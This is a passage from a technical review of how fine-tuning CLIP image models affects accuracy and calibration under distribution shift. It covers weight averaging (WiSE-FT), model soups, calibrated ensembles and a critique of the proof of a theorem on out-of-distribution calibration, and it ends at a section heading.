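The fine-tuned models classify between 44% and 55% of the images in those three sets correctly, compared with 70% to 76% on V2 and R. Their calibration error is large on the sets where they are often wrong, and is much less closely related to how much accuracy they lost relative to zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-R, LP-FT lost almost five points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by only 0.007. On ObjectNet, its accuracy rose slightly, from 54.2% to 54.5%, while its ECE nearly tripled. All four methods became more accurate but less well calibrated on sketches.

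On every shifted set, Lipsum-FT has the lowest error, followed by LP-FT, FLYP and FT. The order holds on V2 and Sketch, which contain all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it doesn't depend on how the evaluators handled classes missing from the smaller sets.

### Smaller and larger CLIP models

Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison, without Lipsum-FT, on CLIP's ResNet-50 (RN50) and on ViT-L/14.

| Method | RN50: accuracy on shifts | RN50: ImageNet ECE | RN50: ECE on shifts | ViT-L/14: accuracy on shifts | ViT-L/14: ImageNet ECE | ViT-L/14: ECE on shifts |
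|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42.5% | 0.0624 | 0.0955 | 70.9% | 0.0590 | 0.0711 |
| FT | 42.0% | 0.0983 | 0.2804 | 64.1% or 66.0% | 0.1056 or 0.0993 | 0.2521 or 0.2036 |
| LP-FT | 41.6% | 0.1042 | 0.3274 | 66.0% or 64.1% | 0.0993 or 0.1056 | 0.2036 or 0.2521 |
| FLYP | 42.7% | 0.0516 | 0.2127 | 71.4% | 0.0729 | 0.1470 |

The double entries reflect a contradiction in the paper. Its detailed appendix table for ViT-L/14 gives the first value in each pair, and its summary table gives the second, with the FT and LP-FT rows swapped. The summary and detailed tables of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues contain the same swap, so their paper doesn't resolve the contradiction. It is therefore unclear whether FT or LP-FT is better calibrated on the largest model. Either way, both have about three times the zero-shot model's calibration error and are five to seven points less accurate under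 shift.

LP-FT ranks second on ViT-B/16, but on RN50 it has the highest calibration error of all the methods, even on ImageNet. Its worst result is on ImageNet-A, where it classifies 18.6% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.5184. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on these images is about 70%.

FLYP beats FT on all three backbones, but its ECE under shift is at least twice the zero-shot model's on each. On RN50, FLYP has a lower ECE than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but more than twice its ECE on the shifted data. On ViT-B/16, LP-FT also has a lower ECE than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and a higher one under shift.

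### Does the ranking hold up?

LP-FT's ranking depends on the training run as well as the backbone. Oh and colleagues reported an earlier run in *General Response*, in which LP-FT on ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 0.1935 under shift, worse than FLYP's 0.1836. Its ECE on ImageNet was 0.0695, worse than the zero-shot model's, and its accuracy under shift was 58.2%, slightly below the zero-shot model's 58.4%. The final paper includes results from both runs, with the older run's accuracies in a second table that has more baselines.

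LP-FT also had less full fine-tuning than the methods it was compared with. Oh and colleagues trained only the head for five of LP-FT's ten epochs and the whole model for the other five, while FT updated the whole model for all ten at the same learning rate. Part of LP-FT's advantage over FT on ViT-B/16 may therefore come from shorter full fine-tuning rather than from the better starting head.

The main finding also holds when ECE is computed with adaptive bins. On the shifted datasets, *General Response* reports an adaptive ECE of 0.0729 for the zero-shot model, 0.1825 for FLYP and 0.1921 for the earlier LP-FT run, all within 0.0015 of the ordinary ECE. The replies leave out Lipsum-FT. They also give no usable figure for FT, because its row in the table of unscaled results repeats the row for FT after temperature scaling.

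The gap almost disappears on class-wise ECE. The averages over the shifts are 0.0115 for the zero-shot model, 0.0114 for LP-FT and 0.0110 for FLYP. On ImageNet, both fine-tuned models score 0.0011, compared with 0.0020 for the zero-shot model.

But these figures can't be correct under the usual definition. For each class, the weighted gaps add up to at most the average probability the model gives that class plus the class's share of the images. The probabilities and the shares each sum to 1 over all classes, so the average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't exceed 2/1,000, or 0.002. For the five shifted sets, the same argument limits the average to about 0.0083, even if the softmax covers only the classes in each set. All three reported averages exceed these limits. The class-wise scores must either follow some other definition or contain an error, so they are weak evidence against the ranking.

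Reruns with new random seeds would be a better test. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report averages over three seeds for LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT on ViT-B/16, and these methods rank the same by ECE as in the earlier paper. However, every ECE value they report for these methods also equals the earlier paper's value rounded to three decimals. For RN50 and ViT-L/14, the figures for FT, LP-FT and FLYP are identical in both papers.

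The accuracies on ViT-B/16 are almost as close. Of the 18 averages for the three methods, 17 differ from the earlier paper's by exactly 0.03 percentage points and the other by 0.02. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report standard deviations across seeds of 0.05 to 0.35 points, so these differences would normally vary much more if the methods had been rerun independently. Their tables therefore can't count as a second measurement of the ranking.

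Nam and colleagues provide a separate measurement for FT and Lipsum-FT, with five runs per method. They also test two other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point. L2-SP penalises changes in the weights, and knowledge distillation penalises differences between the fine-tuned and zero-shot models' predictions. The averages below cover ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch.

| Method | ImageNet ECE | Mean accuracy on four shifts | Mean ECE on four shifts |
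|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.019 | 59.3% | 0.046 |
| FT | 0.034 | 57.1% | 0.134 |
| L2-SP | 0.033 | 57.3% | 0.131 |
| CAR-FT | 0.026 | 59.4% | 0.112 |
| Knowledge distillation | 0.007 | 59.6% | 0.073 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.008 | 62.7% | 0.064 |

The standard deviation across runs is at most 0.004 on any of these datasets, so chance can't explain the gaps between FT, Lipsum-FT and the zero-shot model. The absolute errors are lower than those Oh and colleagues report, even for the zero-shot model, which suggests that the two groups used different prompts or computed ECE differently. But the ratio of FT's error to the zero-shot model's on these four sets is almost the same, at 2.9 here and 2.8 in the other paper.

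CAR-FT and knowledge distillation have nearly the same accuracy under shift as the zero-shot model, yet their calibration errors differ by about half. This is further evidence that a method's accuracy under shift is a poor predictor of its calibration.

Nam and colleagues found the same pattern on DomainNet after fine-tuning on its photographs. FT's ECE on photographs was 0.024, about the same as the zero-shot model's 0.025. But its ECE averaged 0.158 over paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches, compared with 0.044 for the zero-shot model. Lipsum-FT improved ECE on photographs to 0.007, but its average over the other four styles was 0.081, almost twice the zero-shot model's.

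Lipsum-FT does better on negative log-likelihood, which needs no bins. On the four ImageNet shifts it averages 1.52, compared with 1.65 for the zero-shot model and 1.97 for FT. This measure depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and Lipsum-FT's extra correct answers more than make up for its worse calibration, while FT's do not. On sketches, FT is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (48.0% against 46.7%), but its negative log-likelihood is worse (2.55 against 2.25).

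The Lipsum-FT row in the comparison by Oh and colleagues is weaker evidence because its accuracy and calibration may belong to different trained models. Oh and colleagues probably copied the accuracies from the original paper by Nam and colleagues. They print two decimals elsewhere, but the five accuracies that appear in both papers all end in zero and match the one-decimal values that Nam and colleagues published. The ECE values differ between the papers (0.0384 against 0.008 on ImageNet), so they must come from a separate measurement.

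### What other studies found

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares many CLIP models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on all test sets, and few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts. An earlier paper with much of the same text, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), instead describes fine-tuned models as having higher accuracy and "lower calibration error". This is probably a mistake, since the paper calls the result a trade-off, and improving both accuracy and calibration wouldn't be one.

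Both papers also found that zero-shot calibration depends heavily on the pre-training data. CLIP models trained on LAION-80M, a set of captioned web images, were much worse calibrated than standard image classifiers. OpenAI's CLIP is therefore a hard baseline to match, and fine-tuning might do less relative harm to a model that starts with poor calibration.

A fine-tuned CLIP model can also be worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP but better calibrated than a model trained from scratch. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image classification tasks, which included classifying wildlife photographs, mammograms and tissue samples. The models fine-tuned from CLIP and other large pre-trained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both with and without a shift. When zero-shot CLIP is too inaccurate to use for a task, the comparison with training from scratch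 is more relevant.

### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

The most likely cause is that widening the gaps between logits still lowers the cross-entropy loss after the model has fitted its training images. The wider gaps also appear on images other than ImageNet photographs.

In a simplified case with two classes, suppose the model's top logit exceeds the other by 4 on a photograph and by 1.5 on a sketch, so its confidence is 98.2% on the photograph and 81.8% on the sketch. If fine-tuning doubles both gaps, the answers stay the same, but confidence rises by less than two points on the photograph, to almost 100%, and by more than 13 points on the sketch, to 95.3%. The extra confidence does little harm on photographs where the model is nearly always right, but it adds directly to the calibration error on sketches where the model is often wrong. Real fine-tuning also changes the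 features and the answers, so this can only be part of the explanation.

Some experiments on CLIP support this explanation. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right answer from 100% to slightly less and divides the remainder among the other options, so ever wider gaps between their scores no longer reduce the loss. Oh and colleagues added label smoothing to a version of FLYP with an extra constraint on the image encoder. ECE on the shifts fell by 30%, from 0.1803 to 0.1262, and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. But the remaining error was 1.7 times that of zero-shot CLIP, so either this amount of smoothing was too weak or something else contributes to the error.

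Experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues support this. Without correction after training, the models best calibrated under shift were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for spreading out its probabilities. This held for models trained from scratch and for those fine-tuned from large pre-trained models.

Softer labels can also lower accuracy. Mixup trains a model on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. On the shifted data in *General Response*, Mixup lowered LP-FT's ECE from 0.1935 to 0.1426 but also lowered its accuracy from 58.2% to 55.7%.

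If overconfidence builds up as the model fits its training data, a smaller training set might produce less of it. *General Response* includes an experiment with 116,000 ImageNet images, less than a tenth of the usual number, with about 1,280 in the most common class and five in the rarest. Under distribution shift, FLYP's ECE was 0.0929, half its usual value, and its accuracy was 60.5%, slightly higher than with the full dataset, but FT's ECE stayed high at 0.2266. The experiment also changed the class balance, and FT's ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.6%, so the imbalance may have hidden any benefit from the smaller training set.

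Overconfidence can occur without full fine-tuning. *General Response* also covers MaPLe, which learns extra inputs to both encoders and trains 2.85% as many weights as the full model contains. Trained on 16 images per class, MaPLe improved ECE on ImageNet from 0.0599 to 0.0513 but worsened it on four shifts from 0.0712 to 0.0972. Accuracy on the shifts hardly changed.

A more specific explanation for LP-FT involves the head. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) analyzed LP-FT with neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates how a network's outputs change during training. They found that the norm of the head, which measures the overall size of its weights, grows considerably during linear probing because of the cross-entropy loss.

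Larger head weights help in the second stage because a small change in the features then produces a large change in the logits. The features therefore move less, which is the purpose of LP-FT. But large head weights also widen the gaps between logits, and Tomihari and Sato found that this can harm calibration, though temperature scaling can correct it. Large head weights would then be the source of both the feature preservation and the overconfidence.

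Tomihari and Sato tested this on language models, so applying it to CLIP is an inference. Oh and colleagues trained LP-FT's head from random weights, so cross-entropy determined its size from the start, and the head could well have grown in the same way. That would fit LP-FT's high calibration error on RN50, but not its lower error than FT's on ViT-B/16, unless the shorter full fine-tuning or the steadier features outweighed the effect of the larger head. Measuring the head's norm in both models would help test this explanation.

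Head size can't explain FLYP's overconfidence, because FLYP has no separate head. Training rewards wider gaps in the same way in FLYP and LP-FT, but different weights change as a result.

Evidence from outside the CLIP comparisons also suggests that stable features aren't enough to keep both accuracy and calibration. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) ranks linear probing, FT and LP-FT on each of several datasets and then averages the ranks. LP-FT, which was designed to limit changes to the features, came first for accuracy on ID, OOD and corrupted images. For calibration, FT ranked better than LP-FT on OOD data, and linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, ranked better than LP-FT on ID and corrupted data. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. The calibration order of FT and LP-FT on OOD data also matches what Oh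 and colleagues found on RN50 but is the reverse of what they found on ViT-B/16.

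## Does averaging weights with the zero-shot model repair calibration?

LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT all change how CLIP trains. WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", changes the model after training has finished. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune CLIP in the standard way and then average each weight with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has the weights

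$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Averaging produces a single model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run, and you can try a different $\alpha$ without retraining. Since zero-shot CLIP is better calibrated under shift than its fine-tuned versions, mixing its weights back in might also restore some of that calibration.

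### Why averaging raises accuracy

Wortsman and colleagues tested 21 values of $\alpha$ on CLIP ViT-B/16. Six of them show the pattern.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on in-distribution and shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when the user knows nothing about the test images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) repeated the procedure on a pool of CLIP models and also found that the averaged models were often more accurate under shift than either of the models they combined.

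One reason is that the two models make different mistakes. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found many shifted images that the averaged model classified correctly although both original models got them wrong. They illustrate this with a brown dog standing on grass. One model relies partly on backgrounds and gives dog, cow and camel the logits 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because cows usually stand on grass. The other relies partly on fur and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because camels are brown. Averaging the logits gives dog the highest value, 0.4, compared with 0.3 each for cow and camel.

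This works only if the two models' logits are on a similar scale. If the second model were five times as confident, with logits of 2, 0 and 3, the average would be 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and "camel" would win. Lin and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in WiSE-FT. On shifted images, the pre-trained model was well calibrated but the fine-tuned model was highly overconfident, so it had too much influence on the average. To correct this, BANG fine-tunes with label smoothing and Mixup before averaging. BANG raised WiSE-FT's accuracy over the five shifts by about 1.9 points.

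Wortsman and colleagues compared the zero-shot model with models in which they had fine-tuned only the head. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average leaned towards whichever model was better suited to the image. The overconfidence that Lin and colleagues describe comes from full fine-tuning, so the two findings are less opposed than they first seem.

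They also measured confidence differently, using the margin between the highest and second-highest logits rather than probabilities, because the averaging happens before the softmax. The margin shows which model will dominate the average, but not whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. They justified WiSE-FT by its accuracy and used temperature scaling in only one experiment, where they scaled the zero-shot weights of ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP, using ImageNet training images before averaging.

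### From averaged weights to averaged confidence

Suppose that averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the logits. In a two-class task, confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin between the two logits. If the margin in favor of the right class is 1 for the zero-shot model and 5 for the fine-tuned model, their confidences are 73% and 99%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin is 3 and the confidence is 95%. The averaged model keeps most of the fine-tuned model's extra confidence because confidence rises more slowly as the margin grows.

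The result is worse when the models disagree and the fine-tuned one is wrong. If the zero-shot model favors the right class by a margin of 1 and the fine-tuned model favors the wrong class by a margin of 5, the average favors the wrong class by a margin of 2, which is 88% confidence. That is lower than the fine-tuned model's 99%, but the zero-shot model alone would have given the right answer.

Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging logits if the logits change linearly with the weights on the line between the two models. This is always true when only the head has changed. It can be roughly true of full fine-tuning if the weights move only a little, but the equivalence is not exact because a network multiplies the effects of its layers together.

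For example, suppose the margin is the product of one encoder weight and one head weight. Both weights are 1 in the zero-shot model and 2.24 in the fine-tuned model, so the margins are again 1 and 5. Averaging each weight gives 1.62, for a margin of 2.6 and a confidence of 93%, whereas averaging the margins would give 3 and 95%. If both fine-tuned weights were −2.24 instead, their product would still be 5, but both averaged weights would be −0.62. The margin would then be only 0.4 and the confidence 59%, which is lower than either original model's confidence in the same answer.

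Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights, which makes such sign flips less likely. By contrast, averaging two networks that started from separate random weights usually gives a model no better than guessing. For fully fine-tuned CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging weights and averaging logits both improved the trade-off between ImageNet and shifted accuracy, but the results were not identical. The calibration of a weight-averaged model therefore has to be measured.

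### What averaging does to calibration error

Oh and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to four of their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, including CaRot. Each cell below gives the values before and after averaging. Zero-shot CLIP has an ECE of 0.0570 on ImageNet and 0.0736 on the shifted datasets.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifts | ImageNet ECE | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 81.5% → 82.0% | 57.5% → 62.4% | 0.0884 → 0.0714 | 0.2186 → 0.1209 |
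| LP-FT | 82.5% → 82.6% | 59.9% → 61.6% | 0.0505 → 0.0510 | 0.1468 → 0.1395 |
| FLYP | 82.7% → 82.5% | 59.4% → 63.4% | 0.0635 → 0.0773 | 0.1836 → 0.1530 |
| CaRot | 83.1% → 82.4% | 62.6% → 63.8% | 0.0470 → 0.0427 | 0.0791 → 0.0791 |

Averaging helps FT most, removing about two-thirds of its excess calibration error over the zero-shot model, compared with 28% for FLYP and 10% for LP-FT. FT's error falls by about half on ImageNet-A, from 0.3000 to 0.1509, and by about 45% on sketches and ObjectNet. After averaging, error on the shifts is still 1.6 times the zero-shot model's for FT, 1.9 times for LP-FT and 2.1 times for FLYP.

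Averaging also changes which methods are better calibrated: FT is the worst of the four before averaging but better than LP-FT and FLYP afterwards. FLYP gains four points of accuracy under shift, almost as many as FT, but its ECE improves less than a third as much. With averaging, FLYP is more accurate under shift than CaRot without it, but its calibration error is almost twice CaRot's.

Higher accuracy can reduce ECE by itself, because it narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. The sum of accuracy and ECE again gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For FT on the shifts, this sum falls from 79.4% to 74.5%, so about half of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. The sum rises slightly for FLYP, from 77.8% to 78.7%, and for LP-FT, from 74.6% to 75.6%, so by this estimate higher accuracy accounts for all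 of their improvement. The estimate would be too high if averaging had made these two models underconfident in places, but their calibration errors are still largest on the datasets where they are least accurate, which is typical of overconfidence.

LP-FT's small improvement may be partly an artefact. Oh and colleagues don't specify which of their two LP-FT runs they averaged. If they used the earlier run, which had an ECE of 0.0695 on ImageNet and 0.1935 under shift, averaging reduced its ECE under shift by 28%, not 5%. If they used the final run, linear probing could have enlarged the head, which would explain the small gain because the head's larger logits would outweigh the zero-shot model's in the average.

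Averaging leaves CaRot's overall ECE on the shifts unchanged, but ECE improves slightly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and worsens slightly on the other three sets. CaRot trains its model to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average that starts from the zero-shot model, so it may already have most of the benefit of averaging. Wortsman and colleagues show that a moving average that starts from the zero-shot weights is itself a WiSE-FT model, with an $\alpha$ that depends on the decay rate and the number of steps.

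### The choice of $\alpha$

Oh and colleagues write that they picked the $\alpha$ with the lowest ImageNet ECE for each method. FLYP's result is hard to reconcile with this rule, because its averaged model has an ImageNet ECE of 0.0773, worse than 0.0635 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0570 at $\alpha = 0$ (the zero-shot model). They would not have picked this $\alpha$ if their search had included either endpoint. They must have left out $\alpha = 0$ for FT too, since its averaged model's ECE of 0.0714 is also worse than the zero-shot model's.

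Leaving out the two endpoints would not fully explain the discrepancy. A small change in the weights normally changes the probabilities only slightly, so FLYP's ECE at an $\alpha$ just below 1 should be close to 0.0635. The search may have used only a few widely spaced values, or ImageNet images other than those in the final test. Oh and colleagues may have chosen FLYP's coefficient by some other criterion, or the table may contain an error. LP-FT's rise from 0.0505 to 0.0510 is small enough to ignore, and it disappears if the averaged model came from the earlier run.

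A curve of ECE against $\alpha$ would settle much of this, but Oh and colleagues give just one point per method and don't list the coefficients. The sweeps in the WiSE-FT paper and in *Interpreting CLIP* track accuracy instead. The ends of the curve are known, however. At $\alpha = 0$, every method has the zero-shot model's ECE under shift, 0.0736, so a user can always recover that calibration by giving up accuracy on ImageNet. We don't know how much accuracy they would have to give up. In the sweep above, moving from $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.25 lowers accuracy by almost four points on ImageNet but doesn't lower it on the shifts. If that move also recovered most of the calibration, some users would accept the loss.

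Choosing $\alpha$ using ImageNet data alone may also give a poor value. ImageNet accuracy peaks at $\alpha$ between 0.65 and 0.75, where accuracy on the shifted datasets is two to four points below its best. Choosing by ImageNet ECE has a similar weakness, because models with low ECE on ImageNet can have high ECE on sketches.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) points out that WiSE-FT is also limited by using one coefficient for the whole network. If most of the overconfidence came from growth in the head's weights, for example, WiSE-FT could shrink them only by undoing the same fraction of the encoder's fine-tuning.

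### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Weight averaging doesn't have to include the zero-shot model. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged models trained from the same pre-trained weights with different settings. Their "greedy soup" ranks the models by accuracy on held-out images, adds them one at a time, and keeps each one only if the average doesn't become less accurate.

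"Model soups" fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. The best single model reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 47.8% on the shifted test sets. The greedy soup, which averages the weights of a selected subset of the models, reached 81.0% and 50.8%. An ensemble that runs all the models and averages their logits reached 81.2% and 50.8%, but it needs much more compute.

When Wortsman and colleagues combined ViT-B/32 models with different random seeds, the soup and the ensemble both improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration. Two models can therefore be close in accuracy while their confidence behaves differently, so the logit analogy may not be reliable for calibration. WiSE-FT has an advantage over these soups because one of the two models it averages is the fairly well-calibrated zero-shot model.

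A soup needs many training runs, but *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) reduces the number to two. Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models perform better the closer their weights lie to the centre of the region that such models occupy. Their method estimates a point near this centre separately for each layer, using the pre-trained weights as an anchor and the angle between the two models' updates.

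Oh and colleagues report that Model Stock reached 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 62.4% over ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch, using figures from the original paper. Averaged FT scored 63.7% on the same four sets in their own experiments, though the training settings differ. They give no ECE for Model Stock because the original paper has none. Newer work in this area still relies on accuracy. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) also combines two fine-tuned models with the pre-trained one, and selects among the candidates by validation accuracy.

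### Averaging calibrated outputs

Another option is to keep both models and average their probabilities. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, do this in three steps:

1. Take a standard model, which is better on ID data, and a robust one, which is better on OOD data. For ImageNet, these were a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and the zero-shot version.
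2. Fit a separate temperature for each on ID validation data, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy.
3. Run both models on every image and average their probabilities.

Over 11 natural shifts, most of them outside ImageNet, the ensemble averaged 74.5% accuracy on OOD data, compared with 72.3% for the robust models and 65.2% for the standard ones. It was also more accurate than both on ID data. Calibrating first raised the ensembles' average OOD accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7% over a wider set of 14 shifts.

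Tuning the mix for in-distribution (ID) accuracy did even worse, at 72.1%. On ImageNet-R, an equal average of the uncalibrated logits scored 73.1%, but averaging weights tuned on ImageNet lowered this to 64.7% because they favoured the fine-tuned model. Tuning $\alpha$ for ImageNet accuracy in WiSE-FT carries the same risk.

Kumar and colleagues use calibration to improve accuracy, but the calibration doesn't hold under distribution shift. After temperature scaling, the standard and robust models had average ECEs of 0.016 and 0.023 on ID data but 0.113 and 0.068 on OOD data. On ImageNet-Sketch, the scaled fine-tuned CLIP model had an accuracy of 40.5% and an average confidence of 50.6%. They report these errors for the separate models but not for the ensemble, so their results don't show whether the ensemble's confidence is accurate.

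There is some reason to expect averaging the two models' probabilities to give more cautious predictions than WiSE-FT. In the two-class example with confidences of 73% and 99%, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the logits gives 95%. Averaging probabilities can even produce underconfidence. If two calibrated models each give the same class 80% and their errors are independent, the combined evidence supports 94%, but the average is still 80%. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version share most of their training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent and the underconfidence would be smaller. On shifted images, where both models tend to be overconfident, the added caution would move confidence in the right direction. Running both models doubles the computation for every prediction.

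## What does the theorem linking representations to OOD calibration prove?

Weight averaging recovers some of zero-shot CLIP's calibration, but Wortsman and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy. Training for OOD calibration directly is harder, because developers usually have no shifted images to train or test on. Oh and colleagues therefore looked for quantities that limit calibration error on shifted images but can be measured on ImageNet alone. In their theorem, these are the model's calibration error on ImageNet and the smallest singular value of its image features. The singular value is close to zero when some combination of features barely varies between photographs.

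The theorem's main inequality is true but uninformative. Its left side can't exceed 1, and its right side is always at least 512 for CLIP ViT-B/16, so it would hold even for a classifier that guessed at random. The proof uses a more informative result from Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, but a single step discards most of that result's content. The criticisms that follow come from working through the proof, not from a published critique, except where a name is attached.

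### The statement

The theorem concerns a yes-or-no task, in which each image has a label $y$ of 0 or 1. A predictor $f$ takes the image encoder's output $x$, a vector of $d$ features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is 1. For CLIP ViT-B/16, $d$ is 512. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ ID images, every predictor in the chosen class satisfies

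$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(f) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + v \log\frac{N}{v}\right)}\right).$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f)$ is the average of $(f(x) - f_0(x))^2$ over OOD images, where $f_0$ is a calibrated reference predictor. $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(f)$ is the same average over the $N$ ID images.
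- $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ID features, after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
- $\Delta$ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that any single predictor in the class achieves.
- The last term allows for chance in the sample. It shrinks as $N$ grows, and it grows with $v$, the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the class of predictors is.

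A second inequality concerns classification. Let $c(x)$ be the share of images labelled 1 among all those that receive the same score as $x$. The theorem gives the same upper limit for

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[c(x)^2\right] - 1.$$

The left-hand term is a Brier score for yes-or-no labels. Oh and colleagues call the middle term sharpness. For a given share of positive labels, sharpness is highest when all images with the same score have the same label.

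The theorem needs four further assumptions:

1. The predictor is additive, so $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Each $f_i$ can have any shape, but it depends on only one feature.
2. Each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both domains. This is the "matching marginals" assumption, and it leaves the features free to combine differently.
3. Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution.
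4. The shift is a covariate shift, which means that the mix of images changes but the probability of label 1 for a given $x$ does not.

### Distance from one calibrated predictor

The theorem's "calibration error" $\varepsilon$ measures distance from $f_0$. It isn't ECE or any other measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A dataset usually has many calibrated predictors, so a predictor can differ from $f_0$ and still be calibrated.

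Suppose that the true probability of label 1 is 0.9 for half of the images and 0.3 for the other half. A predictor that returns these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A predictor that returns 0.6 for every image also has an ECE of zero, since 60% of the labels are 1. Yet whichever predictor is $f_0$, the other has an error $\varepsilon$ of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Oh and colleagues define $f_0$ as a predictor with the lowest calibration error, but both predictors reach zero, so the definition doesn't determine which one is $f_0$.

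The natural choice for $f_0$ is the true probability, because under covariate shift it is calibrated in both domains, while the constant 0.6 is calibrated only where 60% of the labels are 1. When $f_0$ is the true probability, ECE can't exceed $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, because the gap in each bin is an average of $f - f_0$, and the average absolute value of a set of numbers never exceeds their root mean square. A small $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}$ would therefore guarantee a small ECE on shifted images.

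Lowering ECE on ImageNet doesn't necessarily lower $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$, the term in the theorem. For example, the constant predictor has an ID ECE of zero but an $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.09. Developers also can't measure $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$, because nobody knows the true probability for each image.

### The argument from domain adaptation

The proof starts with a standard argument about models that are trained on one kind of data and tested on another. Ben-David and colleagues set it out for classification in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to regression in *Adversarial multiple source domain adaptation* (2018).

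Write $\varepsilon_D(f, f')$ for the average squared difference between two predictors on domain $D$, and let $f^*$ be the predictor that achieves the best joint error. The argument has three steps:

1. On OOD data, go from $f$ to the reference $f_0$ by way of $f^*$: $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f, f^*)$.
2. Move to ID data. If $S$ is the most that $\varepsilon(f, f')$ can differ between the two domains for any pair of predictors in the class, then $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f, f^*) \le \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f, f^*) + S$.
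3. On ID data, go by way of $f_0$: $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f, f^*) \le \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f^*)$.

Together, these give $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f) + S + \Delta$. The sampling term comes from replacing the average over the whole ID distribution with the average over $N$ images.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on the triangle inequality, according to which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Ordinary distances obey it, but squared distances don't. Take three predictors whose outputs for some image are 0, 0.5 and 1. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, while the two halves of the trip come to only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The correct rule for squares doubles the right-hand side:

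$$(a-c)^2 \le 2(a-b)^2 + 2(b-c)^2.$$

Applying it in both places changes the result to $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le 4\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f) + 2S + 4\Delta$.

The mistake is harmless if the class contains a single $f_0$ that serves both domains, because then $f^*$ is $f_0$, $\Delta$ is zero, and step 2 alone proves the inequality. Oh and colleagues define $f_0$ as a member of the class, but they also keep $\Delta$. It can be positive only if the two domains need different reference predictors, and in that case the factors of 2 matter.

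### What the smallest singular value controls

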